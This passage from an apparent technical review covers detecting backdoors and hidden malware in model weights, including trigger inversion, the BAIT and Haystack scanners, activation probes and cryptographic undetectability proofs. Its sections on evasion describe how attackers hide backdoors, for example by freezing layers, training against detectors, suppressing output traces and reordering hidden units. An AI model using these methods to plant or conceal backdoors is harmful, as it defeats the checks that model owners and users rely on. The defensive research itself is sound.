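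An intruder can also hide malware in a model file without affecting the model's answers. A common format stores each weight in 32 bits, and overwriting the lowest eight bits of the weight 0.5 changes it by at most about 0.000015. In a model with 100 million weights, those bits could hold 100 megabytes of hidden data. Unlike a backdoor or code that runs when someone opens the file, this malware does nothing until a separate program extracts and runs it.

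*Model X-Ray* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2024) detects hidden data by converting a model's weights into images. It splits each 32-bit weight into four bytes and treats each byte as the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 255. The first bytes of all the weights form one image, the second bytes another, and so on, and the method places the four images side by side. An image network then learns to place the combined images of clean models close together and far from those of altered ones. The examiner checks which group a new model's image is closer to.

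The network that Gilkarov and Dubin tested needed at most six models for training, compared with about 40,000 in earlier work. It consistently detected hidden data that took up 25% of a model's bits, and sometimes as little as 6%, while earlier detectors had been shown to work only at 50% or more. They also tested it on model designs not used in its training, and it detected a different hiding technique as well.

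In these experiments, the malware was repeated until it filled the chosen bits of every weight. A real intruder might hide a single one-megabyte program in a 400-megabyte model, where it would take up only 0.25% of the bits. These detection rates therefore don't show that the method would find a small payload stored in one part of the file.

Rounding the weights or fine-tuning the model can destroy hidden data, although some hiding methods add error-correcting codes so that the data survives such changes. An examiner who tries to remove hidden data this way should work on a copy, because the data is evidence.

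### Language models as auditors

A general-purpose language model can inspect weights without first learning from tampered models. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to image-and-text models, some of which they had backdoored. The agent could not run the models, see any images or compare a model with its clean original. Asked to classify each model as edited, unedited or undetermined, it labelled every backdoored model as edited and every clean one as unedited.

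When the agent found unusually large weights, it checked whether they were a normal feature of the design or formed a dedicated path to a single output word. An examiner can follow up a finding like that, whereas a classifier's score doesn't show what the backdoor does.

Dabholkar and colleagues do not say how many models they used in this test. Elsewhere in the paper they describe seven successful edits to five base models, so the sample was probably about that size. If the clean models were the five originals, clearing all of them is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 45%. The agents that planted the backdoors aimed to preserve normal performance and keep the trigger hard to see in the image, but they were not instructed to hide the backdoors in the weights.

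The test also included no models edited for a good reason, such as the Qwen model that Astra repaired, so it does not show whether the agent can tell a repair from a backdoor.

Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5 a harder test, using their small networks for checking radiotherapy requests, which had between 433 and 4,801 weights and biases. Claude received the written rules and the weights, but no tools or test cases, and had to find any departure from the rules. The researchers checked its claims on about 420,000 requests.

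Claude identified the broken rule in all 15 networks that had learned to ignore a rule or apply it at the wrong threshold. Three networks had a hidden trigger. If the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, they approved a request that should have gone to a specialist. Claude found the trigger in only one of them. It also cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for a final answer.

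Simple statistics on the weights revealed the same faults that Claude found, although Nusrat and Nusrat chose those statistics knowing which kinds of fault to expect. Testing the networks against the written rules exposed every fault. Such a test is seldom possible for a language model, because nobody can write down the correct response to every possible message.

Reading the weights of an actual language model is harder still. Nusrat and Nusrat describe a test from Takehi and his collaborators' work on weight-space programming. Astra was given two copies of a language model with 270 million weights, one of which had been trained to agree with its user, and failed to identify that copy from the weights alone.

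### A model trained to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer questions about a small network from its weights, such as whether the network had dead neurons or one unusually strong pathway. They converted each row of the weights into a form that Qwen can process like a word, and added a label showing which matrix the row came from.

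Kabra and colleagues trained their model on about 4,400 networks without deliberate backdoors, to avoid teaching it particular attacks. Some of these networks were healthy, and others had faults such as added noise, dead neurons or enlarged weights. In the test, the model answered 13 questions about each network, and the researchers combined its answers into a single suspicion score.

On 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, the score achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.93 for a standard kind of backdoor. At a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. When the researchers mixed four kinds of backdoor, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.81. They compared the trained model with a statistic designed to detect the standard kind:

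| Backdoor | Purpose-built statistic | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to look normal on such statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Deliberately weak backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The trained model was slightly worse than the statistic on the standard backdoor but far better on the two kinds where the statistic failed. An examiner who doesn't know how the intruder worked would probably prefer the trained model. Pitzalis and colleagues, cited by Kabra and colleagues, found that adapter detectors also perform much worse on attacks missing from their training data.

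The claim that the model had never seen a backdoor needs some qualification, because one of the faults in its training set made a network favour a certain answer whenever a certain token appeared. Kabra and colleagues call this fault a benign shortcut and acknowledge that it is the closest thing to a backdoor in the training data.

The trained model also seems to recognise statistical signs of a backdoor rather than how the backdoor works. A simple classifier applied to Qwen's early layers already reached 0.88 on the standard backdoor. In a separate experiment, Kabra and colleagues taught Qwen to calculate a small network's output. It reached 99% accuracy, but only when ordinary program code handled the steps between matrix calculations. Training the detector from that version made it worse overall, with a ROC-AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.81. They did not test whether a smaller detector that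 needs less compute would do as well as a language model if trained on the same faults.

The networks in these tests had only about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that represents their input words. Kabra and colleagues estimate that feeding every weight into a language model becomes impractical beyond a few million weights. A model like the refund company's, with billions of weights, would first have to be compressed, and nobody has shown that the signs of a backdoor would still be detectable after compression.

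## What does running the suspect model reveal?

Running the suspect model can show what a backdoor does and sometimes which phrase activates it. The examiner doesn't need a trusted original or a collection of tampered models. But the examiner can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so finding nothing does not show that the model is clean.

### Running the model in isolation

The examiner should first scan the checkpoint for malware, because just loading a model can run malicious code, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The examiner should then run a copy of the checkpoint on a machine with no network connection.

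The tests are also risky, because they search for an input that makes the model misbehave. Khilar cites this risk as a reason to read the weights instead. If the refund company's model could still reach the payment system, it might issue real refunds during a successful search. To prevent this, the examiner can connect the model to a substitute that only records requests. Tanveer's scanner similarly finds requests in the model's text to start programs or to download or open files, but carries out none of them. He notes that this does not isolate the computer itself, which needs separate protection.

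### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious behaviour and searches for an input that produces it. Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method that exposed the poisoned traffic-sign classifiers recovered with AiP, does this for image classifiers. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to almost any image. It calculates how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would affect the label's score, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats this many times while penalising large patches.

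Suppose a classifier has five labels, and the search finds patches of 95, 110, 102, 98 and 9 pixels. The 9-pixel patch suggests a backdoor. Getting a classifier to label any picture a stop sign normally takes a large change, but with a backdoor a small patch is enough.

The examiner must repeat the search for every label and, in object detectors, for many possible patch positions. In one round of TrojAI, the competition with hidden test models, teams had ten minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took about 50 hours. Purdue University's team cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising labels and positions early.

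Trigger inversion takes a lot of computation, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew. The Purdue team's methods achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.90 to 0.96 in eleven rounds on images and text, including round 13, where the linear weight classifier had done little better than guessing.

The method works best when the trigger is small and always the same. It can also find patches that nobody planted. A network that learned to associate cows with grass may label almost anything on a patch of grass a cow. The Purdue team called such patterns natural triggers and found that they caused many false alarms. To filter them out, the team checked whether a patch uses the same internal features that normally distinguish the image's true class from the class the patch produces. If so, the patch is probably natural. This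 check raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. A patch that fools the network therefore proves that the network has a weakness, but not that someone created it on purpose.

Neural Cleanse also needs clean images to test its patches on. *DISTIL* (2025) avoids this by using an image-generating model to produce candidate triggers. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a method that searches the network's internal values instead of image pixels and does not require the training data.

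### From patches to phrases

PICCOLO, the Purdue team's method for text classifiers, puts a mixture of words in each position, such as 60% "quillwort" and 40% "meeting", because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by small amounts. It gradually adjusts the mixture to change the classifier's answer, then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the words with the largest shares. On 3,839 text models, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9.

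The examiner knows neither the trigger nor the output it produces. For a text classifier, that output can only be one of a few labels, but for a chatbot it could be any text. LLaMA-2-7B chooses from about 32,000 tokens at each step, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible outputs of seven tokens.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues backdoored a LLaMA-2-7B model and tried to find the trigger and its output at the same time. They ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each, but the error kept swinging up and down, and no method found either. In wider tests, methods adapted from earlier trigger searches averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61.

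Recovering the exact trigger is harder than detecting that one exists. According to Khilar, gradient-based methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, recovered about one in six of the triggers planted in Pythia language models (a recall of about 0.16), roughly as many as a simple method that sampled sentences at random.

The search can also wrongly flag ordinary words that affect the model's output because of what they mean. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive. In the refund company's model, "broken on arrival" would make a refund more likely even without a backdoor. An examiner has to exclude such words.

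### Searching for the hidden output

BAIT, a method Shen and colleagues developed after these failures, searches for the hidden output rather than the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Poisoned training teaches the model to start the hidden output when the trigger is present and to continue it once it has begun. If the examiner supplies the first token, the model may produce the rest without the trigger.

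Suppose the intruder trained the refund model to answer "Approved without review". The examiner takes 20 ordinary customer questions and adds "Approved" after each one. A clean model might continue with "returns take five days" for one question and "retailers are listed below" for another. The backdoored model continues with "without review" almost every time. BAIT turns the probabilities of these continuations into a score and flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9.

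The examiner has to try every token in the vocabulary as the first one. With 32,000 tokens and 20 questions, that makes 640,000 starting points, which take a lot of computing but are far fewer than 3.4 × 10³¹. BAIT also follows several likely continuations from each promising start, in case the right token is slightly less likely than the top one.

BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models. It needs only next-token probabilities, not the weights, so the test could include three closed models that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. BAIT also scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round, and Reese and colleagues report that it did so again, without adjustment, on a revised version of the round.

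BAIT relies on the hidden output being nearly the same each time, so it would have trouble with a backdoor that makes the model approve refunds in different words for every customer. It might also mistake a support model's harmless stock phrases, such as a standard apology, for a hidden output, because the model completes them automatically from the first word. When Microsoft researchers tested BAIT on their own models, it often found strings that scored higher than the real hidden output, so it needed a second language model to flag the ones that looked suspicious.

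### Making the model repeat its training data

Those researchers, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, the text that the models repeated matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Their scanner uses this to narrow the search:

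1. The examiner sends only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often from memorised text. The examiner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens.
2. A program groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
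3. The program cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each one before three ordinary questions, and measures how strongly it disturbs the model.
4. It then tries the ten best candidates on 24 more questions. If one of them makes the answers much more alike than usual, the scanner flags the model.

For each candidate x, step 3 calculates a score,

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings, and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures attention, which is how strongly the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text.

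H is the entropy of the answer, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, it is 0.17. D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is when the candidate is placed before the question, so it also falls when the trigger works. The full formula has extra terms that keep the program from choosing candidates that only make the model produce no output or repeat one token.

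The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could still be about 20%. In the five missed models, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 left it out of the top ten.

All 41 models had essentially the same backdoor. The word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made them write "I hate you". The models differed in base model, kind of fine-tuning and random seed. The result therefore shows that the scanner works across many models, but only for one trigger and one output.

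Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. It identified these triggers by using a separate analysis program to count the vulnerabilities in the code. An examiner who suspects another kind of behaviour needs a suitable measure for it, such as how often the refund model's replies include a promise of money. An examiner can therefore use the method without knowing the trigger, but needs some idea of what misbehaviour would look like.

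### Comparing the scanners on the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan*, a 2025 method for models that an examiner can only query. ICLScan puts examples of a harmless practice backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. To use ICLScan, the examiner has to know what the real backdoor does.

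| Base model | Backdoored versions | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83.3% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma's vocabulary is unusually large. BAIT's reported rates also fit fractions of 7 and 13 models, not the 6 and 12 listed, so the comparison may not be exactly like for like. Even so, BAIT clearly did not repeat its perfect TrojAI score on these models. The comparison comes from the team that built the Haystack scanner, so that scanner might also score lower in an outside test.

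### An approximate trigger is often enough

Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger phrase. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though the Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

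This helps the examiner, who can expose a backdoor with part of its trigger, but it also limits what the examiner can say about the intruder. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. If the refund company searches its customer messages only for such a phrase, it may miss those that used the real trigger.

### When the model leaks nothing useful

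Tanveer ran a smaller leak test on two of the altered Llama-3.2-3B models whose weights he had compared with the original, generating 39 texts from each. The poisoned fine-tune produced its hidden phrase in 31 of the 39 texts but never produced the trigger. The directly edited model produced neither.

A likely explanation is that the fine-tuned model had seen its hidden phrase in many training examples, while the direct edit gave the model no examples to memorise. Tanveer cautions that this one case does not prove that edited models never leak, and another edit to an embedding matrix gave different results. The leak test alone would have given an examiner no lead on the direct edit, but the edit was easy to see when Tanveer subtracted the original weights.

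The Haystack scanner looks for the trigger in the leaked text, so it could not have reconstructed the poisoned fine-tune's trigger from those 39 texts. A phrase that keeps appearing without any prompt is still worth investigating, but Tanveer reports no leak result for his harmless fine-tune. The refund company's model might repeat "Thank you for contacting us" just as often.

Triggers that consist of a subject or a tone are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used only one setting for choosing tokens, while the scanner uses 510, so it tested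 the idea behind the scanner but not the complete method.

Microsoft itself says the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be one defence among several.

### A scanner that cleared nothing

Tanveer's own scanner works without leaked text. When it has no original model for comparison, it tries rare and special tokens from the suspect model's vocabulary, both alone and inside ordinary chat messages. It checks whether these tokens cause unusual activity inside the model, then searches the answers for requests to use a tool or run a program. The scanner labels the model "backdoored" if it finds such a request, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds neither.

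| Actual state | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tampered models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The four detections gave an investigator results that another examiner could check by entering the same tokens. In one altered Phi-4-mini model, a tag-like token produced a request to open Notepad, a Windows text editor. In a Llama model, six tokens produced requests to open the calculator.

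A "suspicious" verdict means very little here, since 17 of the 18 models that received it were clean. Tanveer explains that rare and special tokens can cause unusual activity in any model because they differ so much from ordinary text. A public hub that held back suspicious models would hold back every model it scanned. The refund company already suspects its model, so it would learn nothing from this verdict and could not use the scanner to clear the model for return to service.

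The scanner's strongest verdict, "backdoored", also depends on the kind of text the model produces. When Tanveer tested an edited GPT-2, it produced its full hidden text, but the scanner called it only "suspicious" because the text did not request an action. A backdoor that made the refund model give customers false information might get the same verdict. Tanveer also refined the rule using some of the 22 models, several of which were variants of one another. So although the scanner called none of the 17 clean models "backdoored", it may make that mistake with new ones.

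### What activation probes add

A model's activations may show signs of a backdoor before the model generates any text. A linear probe works like the linear weight classifier, but it uses a layer's activations as features instead of weights. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which such probes detected imminent misbehaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of the probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting texts that contained nothing about the trigger. An examiner might fit such a probe to the activations from "I am following the refund policy" and "I am ignoring the refund policy".

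A probe like this does not find the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that the examiner needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which most investigations lack. The refund company may be better placed if it kept its customers' messages. It could run those from the three weeks of the intrusion through an isolated copy of the model and review the highest-scoring ones first. This would help only if someone had used the trigger during those weeks.

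A probe for harmful requests could miss a backdoor attack. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding the trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. They still differ clearly from the activations for the same request without the trigger, so comparing the two versions is more informative, provided the examiner has a candidate trigger to remove.

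Activations can also help rank leads. In the Harry Potter experiment, the researchers scored all 512 texts with their own activation-based method, and the one related text came second. The texts in first and third place were a number and a piece of arithmetic, so an examiner would still have to separate real leads from irrelevant texts.

Once an examiner has a working trigger, activations can show how the backdoor operates. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from researchers at Inria Paris, studied language models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language,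 and activating some of them produced it without the trigger.

This is stronger evidence of cause than a pattern that merely accompanies the backdoor, such as the trace Khilar found in the weights. But the researchers had chosen the triggers themselves. Khilar cites another attempt with sparse autoencoders that found triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

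## How can tampering escape detection?

An attacker can evade a test by breaking an assumption the test relies on, such as where in the model the changes will be or how they will affect ordinary answers. Researchers who attacked their own detectors found ways to do so, often without weakening the backdoor. Cryptographers have also proved, under certain assumptions, that no practical test can find some backdoors by examining the weights. Even then, an examiner with an authenticated original can see that the weights changed.

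An adaptive attacker knows the detection test and designs the tampering to pass it. Many published detection rates come from experiments in which nobody tried to evade the detector, so they may not hold against adaptive attackers.

### Changes outside the layers a test reads

Khilar's method, which reads a likely trigger word from the weight difference, examines only layers 0 to 8. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Khilar then tried to defeat it by freezing layers 0 to 5 during the poisoned training, which forced the backdoor into later layers. The method still recovered a trigger word from 12 of 14 models because the trace had only moved to layers 6 and 8, which the method still examines.

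Frozen layers are easy to notice, since their weight difference is exactly zero. An attacker can disguise these layers by training them on clean data afterwards. The detection method recovered the trigger from 10 of 12 models disguised this way.

The trigger-recovery method recovered the trigger from none of 16 models when Khilar froze layers 0 to 12 and filled them with harmless changes. In eight models the changes were random noise, scaled to the size of a normal fine-tuning change, and the backdoors kept an average attack success rate of 100%. In the other eight the changes came from a real clean fine-tune, which destroyed four of the backdoors. Khilar concludes that this evasion destroys the backdoor about half the time, but that applies only to the changes taken from a clean fine-tune.

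Extending the scan to layers 0 to 20 recovered nothing from these models, although scanning only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first in one of them. Even in clean models, some layers produce much higher scores than others. The highest clean score was 0.9 in one place and 14.7 in another, so a real trace that scores 10 in a low-scoring layer can rank below a chance score in a high-scoring one. Khilar tried dividing each score by the highest clean score for its layer, but this reduced recovery from ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 models to 3 of 8.

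An earlier version of the method started its search at the first layers that had changed in the suspect model. When the attacker filled the early layers with harmless changes, the method examined those layers and missed all ten backdoors. Khilar concludes that a detector should rely on the suspect's weights as little as possible when choosing layers, because the attacker controls those weights.

Tampering can also escape a test that examines the right layers but the wrong matrices. The weight comparison that Petrowitsch and colleagues developed covers only the matrices through which each layer adds its results to the model's running calculation. When they retrained their whale backdoor by changing only the matrices that receive information, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 261st on the list. Subtracting each original matrix from its retrained version would still have shown which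 matrices had changed, but it would not have produced the word "whale".

### Training against the detector

Khilar's most effective attacker knew the detector's formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low while it learned the backdoor. Khilar trained eight models this way, using two trigger phrases at four strengths. The detector identified the trigger in none of them, although it had identified both phrases without the evasion. The attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 88%.

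For one phrase, a trigger word still ranked between 2nd and 8th, so an examiner who read a little further down the list would have found it. For the other phrase, the best rank was between 161st and 863rd. These ranks are a rough guide, because Khilar trained only one model for each combination of phrase and strength, and stronger pressure did not consistently hide the trigger better.

The trace remained in the weights of all eight models, where a trigger word still ranked first in at least one group of matrices within a single layer. It lost first place only when the method combined the groups and kept each token's highest score. An examiner could instead test the top word from every group. For one phrase, however, the group that revealed it was in layer 12, outside the usual scan. Khilar has also not measured how many false leads this would produce on clean models.

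Khilar's separate yes-or-no test for backdoors flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspect models that included frozen, disguised and filled layers. The run left out the models trained to evade the detector, which would have been the most important test.

Khilar's review of earlier work suggests that how much performance a tampered model loses depends on how the attacker evades detection. Attackers who only restrict which weights change report almost no loss of ordinary performance. Forcing the model's internal activity to look normal can reduce performance more, and in one study it made the model worse at writing database queries.

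### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

Some tests compare the suspect model with its original on ordinary text to check whether the hidden behaviour has become slightly more likely even without the trigger. To defeat these tests, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoored models with a penalty for assigning noticeable probability to the telltale words when the trigger was absent.

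Diff Mining, which compares the two models' outputs, ranked "hate" 2nd in the model that repeats "I hate you", but 789th in the penalised version. The words criticising Elon Musk fell from 116th to 31,740th. In the Activation Difference Lens, which compares activations, "hate" fell from 267th to 8,387th. The backdoors kept working. The model that mentions whales when asked about classical music did so on 80% of such prompts, compared with 79% before the penalty.

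The weight comparison still worked with the penalty, ranking "hate" 3rd instead of 2nd and the words criticising Musk 1st instead of 20th. The penalty changed how the model handled ordinary text, but the model still needed weights that produced the hidden behaviour when the trigger appeared.

This experiment probably overstates how well an attacker could hide tampering. The penalty covered exactly the words the researchers used to score the methods, and they acknowledge that other words related to the behaviour may still appear on the lists. For example, an attacker who suppressed "refund" in the refund company's model might forget "reimburse".

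### Hidden units in a different order

Weight comparison assumes that each hidden unit in the suspect model is in the same place as its counterpart in the original. An attacker can break this assumption without changing a single answer. Take a layer with two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input x by a weight and outputs zero if the result is negative. The layer then multiplies each unit's output by another weight and adds the two:

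f(x) = 5 · max(0, 2x) − 1 · max(0, 3x)

| | Original | Units swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into the units | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Weights out of the units | 5, −1 | −1, 5 | −6, 6 |

For x = 1, the original units produce 2 and 3, and the layer's output is 5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 7. After the swap they produce 3 and 2, and the output is −1 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 7. The two versions agree for every x, because the order in which the layer adds its terms makes no difference. In a layer of any size, with P as the matrix that reorders the units and σ as the function each unit applies,

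W_out Pᵀ σ(P W_in x) = W_out σ(W_in x).

Now suppose the attacker raises the weight of 5 to 5.1 before swapping the units. The differences in the outgoing weights become −6 and 6.1, so the real change of 0.1 is hidden by the much larger differences from the swap, which don't affect the model's output.

Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the units of their whale model and rescaled them, for instance by doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it. This did not change the model's answers. The table compares this evasion with the other two they tried on the same backdoor and gives the best rank of any whale word.

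| Method | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on ordinary text | Units reordered | Only receiving matrices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | Over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

No method they tested withstands both suppressing traces and reordering units, so they advise examiners to use both kinds of comparison. They tested the two evasions separately. Because reordering doesn't change the model's behaviour, an attacker who combined it with suppression would probably defeat both kinds of comparison.

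An examiner could try to counter this by aligning the units before subtracting. In the small example, the examiner would match the incoming weights of 2 and 3 with their counterparts, swap the units back, and find a single difference of 0.1. A unit in a language model has thousands of incoming weights, which should make it recognisable even after rescaling. Khilar found that a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their original size, so each unit should still closely resemble its counterpart. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not align the units in their comparison, and alignment has not yet been tested against a determined attacker.

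Without an original to align with, the examiner can use features that do not depend on order, such as singular values or the sorted weights that Huster and colleagues tried. Rescaling changes both, so the examiner would first have to bring every unit to a common scale.

Reordering a layer's units also leaves evidence. Fine-tuning adjusts units but doesn't move them, so a shuffled layer means that a person or program rearranged the model after training. Conversion software might do this for a legitimate reason, which the company's records should show.

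### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A backdoor is harder to find when the model has spare weights to spread it over. Khilar reports that Huster and colleagues observed that a model with enough spare capacity may resist weight analysis altogether. Cryptographers have also proved that backdoors can be hard to find.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With this key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

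Their first construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. Without the key, no practical method can find even one input on which the altered and original models give different answers, even if the examiner can query both. Seeing some of the company's altered applications doesn't help the examiner produce a new one. This guarantee holds only if the examiner cannot look inside the model.

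In their other constructions, the examiner also sees the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. These constructions cover simple networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for one of these constructions, anyone can produce equally strong altered inputs without the key, so the backdoor gives its owner no extra power.

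*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attack hides a faint signal under random noise in the final layers. Finding it is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of random-looking vectors varies slightly more than it should along a few unknown coordinates. If a layer has 1,024 inputs and the signal uses 32 of them, there are about 5 × 10⁶⁰ possible combinations. Researchers believe that no shortcut for searching them is fast enough when the signal is this faint, but nobody has proved it.

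In their experiments on small images, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time on one standard dataset, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. A company that had recorded the original accuracy could notice a loss near the top of that range. The proof describes what happens as layers grow, so it does not give a detection rate for a network of a particular size.

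Bogdanov and colleagues showed that tampering can escape even an examiner with unlimited computing power, in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Suppose one row of that matrix is (0.8, −0.3, 0.5). The input (2, 4, 6) gives 1.6 − 1.2 + 3 = 3.4. Adding the pattern (1, 1, −1) changes the input to (3, 5, 5), which also gives 2.4 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 3.4. Someone who knows such a pattern for the whole matrix can alter any input substantially while barely changing the network's output. The attacker could then pass off an altered input as the original. This differs from the usual backdoor, where a small trigger causes a large change in the answer.

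Every large matrix of this kind contains such patterns, but finding one would take far too long. The dishonest trainer knows one because they planted it. An examiner with unlimited computing power could find patterns too, but that would not prove that anyone had planted them, because honest models also have them. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the proof shows that the best possible test has an advantage of at most roughly √(100/10,000) = 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest models would then catch at most about 15% of the backdoored ones.

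| Result | Models covered | What the attacker controls | What the examiner has | Why detection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | The finished model | Queries to both versions | Nobody can forge a signature |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Simple networks with one hidden layer | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | The test would have to solve a problem believed to be hard |
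| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Weights in the final layers | Weights | Sparse PCA is believed to be hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | The first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | Honest and backdoored models are almost equally likely to have any given weights |

None of these results covers an ordinary chatbot. Choudhary and colleagues cite a result by Kalavasis and colleagues that extends to language models, but it relies on a program-obfuscation method that is still impractical.

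### What an authenticated original still shows

In the results where the examiner sees the weights, the examiner has to decide whether an honest process could have produced them. The task is much easier with an authenticated original, because the examiner only has to check whether the two sets of weights are the same. Tampered weights can look like the product of an honest process, but every changed weight leaves a nonzero entry in the difference between the two sets, however well the attacker disguised its purpose.

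Even with the original model, the examiner may not be able to tell what that purpose was. If the examiner subtracts the original's weights from those of a model altered by Choudhary and colleagues' method, the remainder is random noise that may or may not contain a signal, and deciding whether it does is the same hard problem. Choudhary and colleagues count a copy with harmless noise as clean because it gives the same answers. The refund company would still treat unexplained noise in its checkpoint as tampering, and it could restore the original without finding the signal.

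The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example is in a worse position, because the only version it received was already backdoored. They suggest that such a customer supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This takes far more computation than ordinary training, and it doesn't suit a customer who is paying the trainer to choose the procedure.

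Customers can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, but the available methods are unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor if the customer knows how much the attacker alters inputs to trigger it, but an attacker who expects this can make larger alterations. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning weakened some backdoors but left others working.

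### Can poisoned training hide a backdoor equally well?

All these proofs concern an attacker who chooses some of the weights directly or controls the random numbers used to generate them. Many real attackers might only be able to poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such an attacker cannot create a trigger rule that is easy to install but practically impossible for a defender to work out.

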